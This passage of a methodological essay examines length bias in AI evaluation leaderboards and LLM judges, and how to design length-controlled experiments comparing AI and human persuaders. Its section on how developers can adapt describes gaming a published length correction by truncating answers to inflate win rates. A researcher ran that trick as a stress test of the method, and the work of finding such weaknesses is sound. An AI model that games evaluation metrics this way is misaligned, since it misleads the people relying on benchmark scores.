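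Arena can still produce an estimate for such a model because it uses the length effect estimated from all the others. That works only if voters respond to the length of this model's answers as they do to the length of other models' answers. If the model's answers are far longer than any others on the site, the correction also extrapolates beyond the data. In the quiz study, Claude and the human persuaders came close to this extreme, and the estimates were imprecise as a result.

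### How developers can adapt

Once a correction formula is published, developers can try to exploit it. Dubois and colleagues tried this on their own method by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost and the answers of equal length won, so the regression predicted a high win rate at equal length. The correction therefore raised the win rate from 3.7 percent to 25.9 percent. The penalty on φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate.

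Developers are probably more likely to respond to a length correction by working on features whose advantage it leaves intact, such as formatting, than by releasing a chatbot that answers in fragments. *Judging the Judges* also compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the simple code for bold text, headings and lists. Its five judges had bias scores between +0.10 and +0.76 in favour of markdown, and for every judge except Llama 3.3 this score was larger than the one for padding. Two human annotators who saw 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

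Arena corrects for markdown, but developers could use other features to win votes. In the French data, each standard deviation of vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8 percent higher odds of winning, twice the figure for length, and Arena's original style control doesn't include vocabulary variety. Adding every such feature to the regression would make the ranking reflect less and less of the answer itself, because a varied vocabulary, for example, may simply mean that the answer covers more material.

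### Comparing answers of similar length

Researchers can compare only answers of about equal length instead of estimating the effect of length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this to check whether a modified reward model led to better answers than an ordinary one. The researchers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, which left between 100 and 250 pairs in each of three tests. The answers produced with the modified model won 58, 57 and 52 percent of these comparisons.

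Comparing only responses of similar length avoids any assumption about how length affects votes, but it discards most of the data. With 250 pairs, a win rate of 52 percent has a 95 percent interval from about 46 to 58 percent. With only 100 pairs, even a win rate of 58 percent would be compatible with no difference. The remaining pairs may also be unusual. A model that is good at thorough explanation will tend to match a terse rival's length only on questions that need little explaining, so the comparison leaves out that strength.

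Wider length bands keep more data. The length-balanced win rate uses two bands, one for comparisons in which the model wrote more than the baseline and one for those in which it wrote less, and averages their win rates. Suppose a model writes more than the baseline on 90 of 100 instructions and wins 54 of those, or 60 percent. It writes less on the other ten and wins three, or 30 percent. Its raw win rate is 57 percent, and its length-balanced win rate is 45 percent.

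Half of the balanced score depends on only ten answers, which raises its standard error from about 5 points to nearly 8. The score is also easy to manipulate. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, the truncation trick raised the balanced score by 40.8 points and the regression-corrected score by 8.5. The balanced score's correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, only slightly better than the uncorrected score's 0.94.

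#### Separating information from length

According to Borisov and colleagues' summary, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides a win rate into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does. It measures information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how hard the answer's text is to predict from the question, and argues that longer answers win mainly because they have more information mass. The paper also proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer from the same length band.

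If that argument is right, much of what looks like length bias is a preference for information. But text that is hard to predict isn't necessarily useful. For example, one of the paper's prompts instructed a model to wander off topic and add unrelated anecdotes, and such an answer could score high on entropy without containing any useful information.

Later work on judges that assess image descriptions confirms that informative answers can mislead. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) separated cases in which the more informative answer was correct from those in which it was wrong. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32 percent of cases, the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50 percent, accuracy fell to only slightly better than guessing. The judges apparently relied on how informative an answer looked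 instead of checking it against the image.

The same study measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is correct minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. On that measure, the two reward models in the mathematics test would score about +34 and −25 points. The measure requires known correct answers, but it separates a preference for length from a preference for correct answers that happen to be long. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) builds this comparison into a benchmark by pairing short correct answers with long wrong ones, and long correct answers with short wrong ones.

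### Methods in use in 2026

Public leaderboards, including Arena and Compar:IA, still use regression to correct for length. Researchers also still use AlpacaEval's regression in their own evaluations. For example, *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied it to personalised answers.

Arena has also begun to rely less on votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) that uses signals such as whether people download the resulting files or have to ask again. Wordiness should affect these signals less than it affects votes between two answers, though a confident summary could still persuade someone to accept poor work.

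As a simpler check, many papers count how often the longer answer won. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that the longer answer won less than half the time and concludes that its judge didn't systematically prefer length. The judge could still have rewarded padding if the shorter answers were usually better.

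## How to design a length-controlled comparison

An AI can out-persuade a person because it writes more and the extra text changes opinions. It may also choose better arguments or sound more patient, which would help it even if both sides wrote the same number of words.

The total effect includes both paths. It is the difference in average opinion between people who talk to an AI and people who talk to a person, when each persuader writes as much as it likes. The effect at a fixed length is the same difference when both persuaders write a set number of words. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it as:

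CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

Here Y(1, m) is a participant's final opinion after talking to an AI that writes m words per message, Y(0, m) is the same participant's opinion after talking to a person who writes m words per message, and E is the average over participants. Each participant can have only one of these conversations first, so researchers have to compare groups. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) explains that an experiment can estimate this effect if it randomises both variables, here the persuader and the length. If it randomises only the persuader, researchers must again rely on the assumptions of mediation analysis.

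### Why one matched length isn't enough

The effect at a fixed length can change with the length. In this invented example, both sides persuade better with longer messages, but the AI gains more from the extra words:

| Words per message | Person's impact (pp) | AI's impact (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 150 | 9.5 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 10 | 13 | 3 |

If the person normally writes 50 words and the AI 300, the total effect is 13 − 8 = 5 points. Capping the AI at 50 words removes the whole lead, so length seems to explain all five points. Helping the person write 300 words leaves the AI three points ahead, so length seems to explain only two. Both calculations are correct. For this reason, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) advises against subtracting the effect with the mediator (here, length) held at a fixed level from the total effect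 and treating the remainder as the effect that runs through the mediator.

The pattern could also be the reverse, with the AI ahead at 50 words and people catching up once they have room to develop a case. With its cap, the debater study measured the AI's lead at only one length, about 55 words, and a tie at that length is compatible with almost any lead at 300 words.

Varying only the length of the AI's arguments is easier, because no person has to write more. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) did this with language models as both persuaders and listeners, and found that longer arguments generally persuaded better, especially on questions with objective answers. Such an experiment shows how much length helps an AI, but it can't by itself show how much of AI's lead over people comes from length. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) points out that the effect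 of a mediator (here, length) with the treatment (here, AI rather than human authorship) held constant is not an indirect effect of the treatment.

### What to hold equal

Word count per message is only one of several things that researchers could equalise, and each choice tends to help one side.

| Held equal | Question it answers | Side it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | Who persuades better with messages of this size? | People at 50 words, AI at 300 |
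| Total words | Who makes better use of a fixed amount of text? | The side that can make its case in fewer turns |
| Writing time | Who persuades better in the same working time? | AI, by a wide margin |
| Reading time | Who persuades better for the same amount of the audience's attention? | The side whose text is easier to read |
| Number of claims | Whose claims persuade better? | People who argue from values or experience, which the count leaves out |

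Equalising one of these can leave another unequal, or even reverse the difference. In the debater study, the coached debaters took 110 seconds over each reply, while the capped AI took 92. But the AI's conversations had more turns, so its delays totalled 9.8 minutes per conversation, compared with 8.6 for the debaters.

Conditions with equal total words can also differ in format. An AI could use 300 words for six short replies or one long message, and these probably don't persuade equally well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and the gap for GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points, though extra text may explain some of these gaps. A study that fixes total words should also fix the number of turns, or at least report it.

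Reading time is the most relevant quantity for a campaign that has to compete for attention. At 240 words a minute, a debater's 54-word reply takes 14 seconds to read and the AI's 294-word reply takes 74. Software can record how long a participant waits before typing, but not how much of that time is spent reading. Removing each message after a set time would enforce a limit, but it would be odd in a conversation and suits single messages better.

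A study that limits the number of claims also needs to limit the number of words. If an AI is allowed only three claims but still writes 300 words, it will fill the space with something other than claims, and the study will compare a padded message with a short one.

### Giving people more time and help

Capping the AI's replies at human length measures its lead at that length. To measure the lead at the AI's length, researchers have to help people write more. The elite debaters typed about 34 words a minute, so a 294-word reply would take them nearly nine minutes, and six would take 52. Few online participants would wait that long.

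Preparing text in advance would remove most of the typing during debates. Writing a 300-word answer to each of ten common objections on ten issues would take 30,000 words, or about 15 hours of typing. Three issues would take 9,000 words and four and a half hours, less than the eight hours of paid research the debaters did before the first study. The debater study banned pasting, but researchers could instead watch the debaters write their answers and build a platform that inserts only those passages.

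A team could also share the work, with one member choosing the reply and the others adapting prepared passages to fit. But a team might catch up with the AI because its members know more between them, rather than because they can type more. Comparing a team with a single debater at the same response length would show how much the extra people add.

Alternatively, the two sides could exchange letters over several days. One person could then write 300 words alone, and researchers could delay the AI's replies to match. More participants would probably drop out, and those who stayed might care unusually strongly about the issue.

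If people with this kind of help matched the uncapped AI, their main problem would have been speed. If they still trailed at 300 words, the AI would probably have more material or tailor it better to the listener.

### Length as an experimental treatment

Researchers can randomly choose which message someone reads, but they can't change a message's length, or any other feature of its text, without changing something else about it. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, describe research on texts as depending on a codebook function, a rule that reduces each document to the feature of interest, such as whether a candidate's biography mentions a legal career. Word count is an unusually simple rule, so coders will hardly ever disagree about it, but it discards everything else that could persuade a reader.

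Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show that randomly assigning texts is not enough to identify the effect of one feature, because another feature may vary along with it. They call this problem aliasing. If the long messages in an experiment also contain more statistics, the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of the statistics, however many people take part. They reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals that used text as a treatment. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66 percent were open to aliasing and 97 percent used only one text per condition.

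Whether a study needs to separate length from what usually comes with it depends on the question. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of documents that have a feature from the effect of the feature itself. Randomly assigning people to long or short messages is enough to estimate the effect of long messages, including whatever usually comes with length. That is all a charity needs to decide how much its chatbot should write, but a researcher studying length bias needs the effect of length itself, and so has to hold the information in the messages constant.

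Fong and Grimmer recommend using many versions of the text in each condition and measuring other features that might differ. More versions also make the estimate more precise. If messages vary in impact as much as they did in the model-size study, comparing ten long messages with ten short ones has a standard error of 1.5 points from the choice of messages alone. With 100 of each, it falls to 0.5.

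Researchers who search their messages for other features that predict persuasion may find one that does so only by chance. Egami and colleagues suggest randomly splitting the data, using one part to decide what to measure and the other to estimate its effect.

### Ways of enforcing a length

#### Prompting to a target

The simplest method is to tell the model how many words to write. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of how well such instructions are followed, found that models usually follow short targets but struggle with long ones. The debater study corrected for this by resetting each model's target daily, which matched the average length but not the spread. Researchers can check both the average and the spread by comparing the two sides' full distributions of message length.

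A length instruction can also change what a model writes. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) warns that steering a model's text towards one feature is "rarely 'surgical'" and will probably disturb related features. A model told to write 50 words may also write more bluntly. Giving human writers the same instruction removes one difference between them and the model, though people may respond to it differently than the model does. Fact-checkers and raters who don't know which condition a text came from can look for unintended changes in claims and tone.

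#### Rejecting and regenerating

Software can instead discard every draft outside a range, such as 45 to 55 words, and ask for another. If one draft in five falls within the range, this takes five drafts on average, and about one reply in nine will still have no acceptable draft after ten attempts. The accepted drafts may also be unusual, because a model that normally writes 300 words may produce 50 mainly when it has a simple point to make.

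Researchers should record how many drafts each reply took and whether some issues needed far more drafts than others. They can also compare the accuracy of accepted and rejected drafts. The equivalent for human writers is a form that rejects short answers, as in the experiments by Bai and colleagues, and it may lead people to pad.

#### Cutting off

Cutting every message at the fiftieth word sets an exact maximum but damages the text. A reply that opens by acknowledging the other person's concern may use most of its 50 words before it reaches an argument. Only the side that writes long messages is affected, so this method makes the AI look worse than if it had planned for the limit. Cutting at the end of a sentence helps a little. To measure the damage, researchers can compare messages cut to 50 words with messages the same model wrote for a 50-word limit.

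#### Rewriting

A language model can shorten the AI's messages or lengthen the human ones, but rewriting tends to change other things, such as spelling and tone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting error by scoring film reviews with a reward model. They added typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors, and in one example the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, although the first letter should have made no difference.

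Their solution is to rewrite twice. They rewrote the rewritten review so that it began with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions had correct spelling, so comparing them gave the correct effect, zero. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions, and that these changes don't alter the effect of the feature being studied.

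For length, the first assumption is doubtful. A model that shortens a 300-word message to 50 words has to leave out information. When it expands the result back to 300 words, it can't recover what it omitted, so it will pad or invent. Comparing the 50-word version with the expanded one would come close to measuring the effect of padding. If the original message were short, the comparison would instead measure the effect of whatever the model chose to add.

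This may help explain why Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers showed. They suggest that other differences between the answers may account for most of the apparent length bias. Their result is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons, but it is weaker evidence that reward models ignore useful extra content.

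*DynaCF* (2026) trains reward models to rely less on features such as length. It automatically rejects shortened answers that share too few tokens with the originals or, for some kinds of text, lose any of the numbers. Neither check would catch a missing "not", so a person should still read a sample.

Having an AI model rewrite a debater's message to adjust its length also makes the message partly the AI's work. Researchers can test how much this matters by having the same model rewrite some human messages without changing their length. If those messages become more persuasive, the rewriting is changing something other than length that affects persuasion.

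#### Selecting similar lengths afterwards

The easiest method is to let everyone write freely and keep only conversations of similar length. In a live conversation, this can undo the benefits of random assignment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against dropping observations based on anything the treatment could have affected, and whether the persuader is an AI or a human clearly affects length.

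For example, suppose that neither message length nor the kind of persuader has any effect. Keen participants move ten points and reluctant ones move four, whoever they talk to. Human persuaders write 150 words a message to keen participants and 50 to reluctant ones, while the AI writes 300 and 150. An analyst who keeps only the conversations with 150-word messages will compare keen participants who talked to a person with reluctant ones who talked to the AI, so human persuaders will appear six points more persuasive.

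Comparing participants' initial opinions in the selected conversations may reveal the problem, but only if those opinions are related to keenness. Selection is safer with messages written in advance, because readers can't affect their length. If software assigns these messages at random, the readers of any two sets will still be comparable.

Statistical adjustment has the same weakness. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, tailoring answers to the user also changed their length. The effect of tailoring was no longer significant after adjustment for length, but the researchers note that their analysis can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of length.

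Some researchers drop only the cases with extreme differences in length, which is a weak check. *PerSo* (2026) tests whether models can identify the more successful of two Reddit replies. The researchers repeated the test without the 33 pairs, out of 200, in which the successful reply was more than 4.97 times as long as the other. Every model's accuracy fell modestly and the ranking hardly changed, so they concluded that length had a limited effect.

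But those 33 pairs were the top quarter of the cases in which the successful reply was longer, so there were about 132 such cases. Always choosing the longer reply would therefore be right about 66 percent of the time in the full set and about 59 percent in the reduced set. The models' accuracy fell modestly, as we would expect if they relied partly on length.

### A full design

To separate length from delay, researchers need to vary each of them for both kinds of persuader. With two lengths and two delays, this takes eight groups, plus a control group that has a neutral conversation. The results here are invented impacts in percentage points:

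| Persuader | 50 words, 30 s | 50 words, 120 s | 300 words, 30 s | 300 words, 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| People | 9 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

Each comparison between groups answers a different question:

| Comparison | Result (pp) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI minus people, at the same length and delay | 1, 0, 3 and 2 | AI's lead in each of the four settings |
| AI at 300 words minus AI at 50 | 4 at 30 s, 3 at 120 s | How much longer messages help AI |
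| AI at 30 s minus AI at 120 s | 1 at 50 words, 2 at 300 | How much faster replies help AI |
| AI's gain from longer messages minus people's gain | 2 at either delay | Whether AI makes better use of extra words |
| AI at 300 words and 30 s minus AI at 50 words and 120 s | 5 | The cost of capping length and speed together |

The last comparison resembles the cap in the debater study. Shortening the messages removes four of the five points if done before slowing them down, and three if done after. Slowing them down removes the remaining one or two points. The share due to length therefore depends on the order of the changes.

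Adding a 150-word condition would show whether the gains level off. Two more groups, in which AI and people write as they normally do, would measure the total effect.

People can produce 300 words in 30 seconds only with prepared text, and probably only in teams. All four human groups should therefore have the same teams and prepared text, so that the amount of help doesn't vary with length. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers should also test the AI's instructions at each length on participants outside the main experiment.

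#### Delay and display

Messages also have to appear on screen in the same way for everyone. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied votes on Compar:IA. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had already answered, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one almost at once. Across the 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same text won an average of 57 percent of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared at once. Voters also called it less complete and more often incorrect when it appeared at once.

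A study that showed the AI's text gradually and people's messages all at once could therefore produce a difference unrelated to the arguments. That effect was found in side-by-side votes, though, and may be smaller in conversation, where people are used to whole messages appearing after a pause.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng found no detectable benefit from a longer wait among answers that appeared gradually. But each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. Delay can therefore reduce the number of turns and the total word count. The simplest solution is to fix the number of turns in the eight main groups and let it vary in the two unrestricted ones.

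Delay may not have a consistent effect either. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) compared waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds. Some participants took a slower answer as a sign of deliberation, but at 20 seconds others began to doubt that the system was working. Results from delays this short are a poor guide to the effect of the 92-second delay in the debater study.

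#### Sample size and analysis

A difference between two leads is harder to detect than the leads themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the common rule that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. Suppose final opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for initial opinions. Detecting the two-point difference in how much AI and people gain from length, averaged over both delays, would then take about 1,570 conversations in each group, or 12,500 in all, half of them with human persuaders.

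A cheaper version could leave out the two human groups with 30-second delays, which are the hardest to run. It would still separate the effects of length and delay for the AI and measure the AI's lead at both lengths with slow replies.

Researchers should analyse every conversation in its assigned group, even if some messages missed the target length. Dropping those conversations would be another form of selection after the fact.

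A second survey could test whether persuasion through length fades faster than other persuasion. It should probably come within weeks, because differences between lengths would be very hard to detect after several months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that after five to ten months, AI's impact had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over people had fallen to 1.5.

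### Showing that two persuaders are equal

Even if AI's lead disappears when response lengths are matched, the two sides may still differ. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* stresses that failing to reject the hypothesis of no difference doesn't necessarily support equivalence.

In an equivalence test, researchers decide before seeing the data how small a difference would have to be not to matter. They then test whether they can rule out anything larger in either direction. With a margin of Δ, the two tests in *Equivalence Tests* amount to:

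lower test = (difference + Δ) / standard error

upper test = (difference − Δ) / standard error

In a large sample, the lower test's result must be above 1.645 and the upper test's below −1.645. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that this is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90 percent rather than the usual 95 because each of the two tests is one-sided, with a 5 percent error rate.

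The capped AI and the coached debaters tied, with a 95 percent interval of −1.7 to +1.6 points, which implies a standard error of 3.3 / (2 × 1.96) = 0.84. With a margin of one point, the tests give +1.19 and −1.19, and the 90 percent interval runs from about −1.4 to +1.4, so the study doesn't show that the two were within a point of each other.

Choosing a margin of 1.5 points now and declaring the two equal would be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls limits taken from the data "exclusion bounds" because they show which differences the results rule out but don't show that the remaining differences are too small to matter. By the 2.8 rule, the debater study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 2.4 points, more than half of the uncapped AI's 4.1-point lead.

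#### How much more data it would take

If the true difference is zero, an 80 percent chance of passing both tests requires this standard error:

Δ / (1.645 + 1.282)

The 1.282 corresponds to a 10 percent chance of failing each test, which leaves an 80 percent chance of passing both. For a margin of one point, the standard error has to be 0.34. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the study would need (0.84 / 0.34)², or about six times as much data. It would need about 8,400 conversations with the capped AI and 6,500 with coached debaters, instead of 1,396 and 1,081.

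The answer changes a great deal with the margin and the true difference:

| Margin (pp) | True difference (pp) | Standard error needed | Times the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 24 |

A two-point margin needs a smaller sample than a one-point margin, but the AI would count as equal even if it kept almost half of its original lead. With a one-point margin, it could keep only about a quarter, which is easier to defend as a small difference.

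These figures also assume that the number of debaters grows with the number of conversations. The study had 43 coached debaters, so six times as many would be about 260, and there may not be that many willing people at that level. The same 43 could have more conversations instead, which would work if they are all about equally good. If their abilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the figure the researchers used, the study would need 6.6 times as many conversations. If the standard deviation were two points, it would need about 26 times as many, because extra conversations don't reduce the uncertainty from having only 43 people.

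### What to report

Readers can judge whether a comparison was fair only if they know what each side actually wrote. A published study should include:

- The results with and without length limits, with a confidence interval for each. If the researchers claim that two sides are equal, they should give the margin and say when they chose it.
- The distribution of words per message for each side, including the median and the extremes. A target or an average isn't enough.
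- Total words and the number of turns per conversation, and who ended the conversation.
- The delays that participants experienced, and whether text appeared gradually or all at once.
- Claims per conversation, claims per 100 words and the share of claims that are accurate. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and 95.7 percent of them passed the accuracy threshold, so a high count doesn't imply low accuracy. Participants' impressions are no substitute for fact-checking. In the debater study, the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.
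- How the researchers enforced the length, with the number of drafts they rejected, messages they cut or conversations they dropped.
- The number of human persuaders, their qualifications and recruitment, and the time, preparation and tools they had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks for similar details about human baselines.
- The transcripts or, where privacy prevents this, the measurements taken from them. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and the measurements for the rest.
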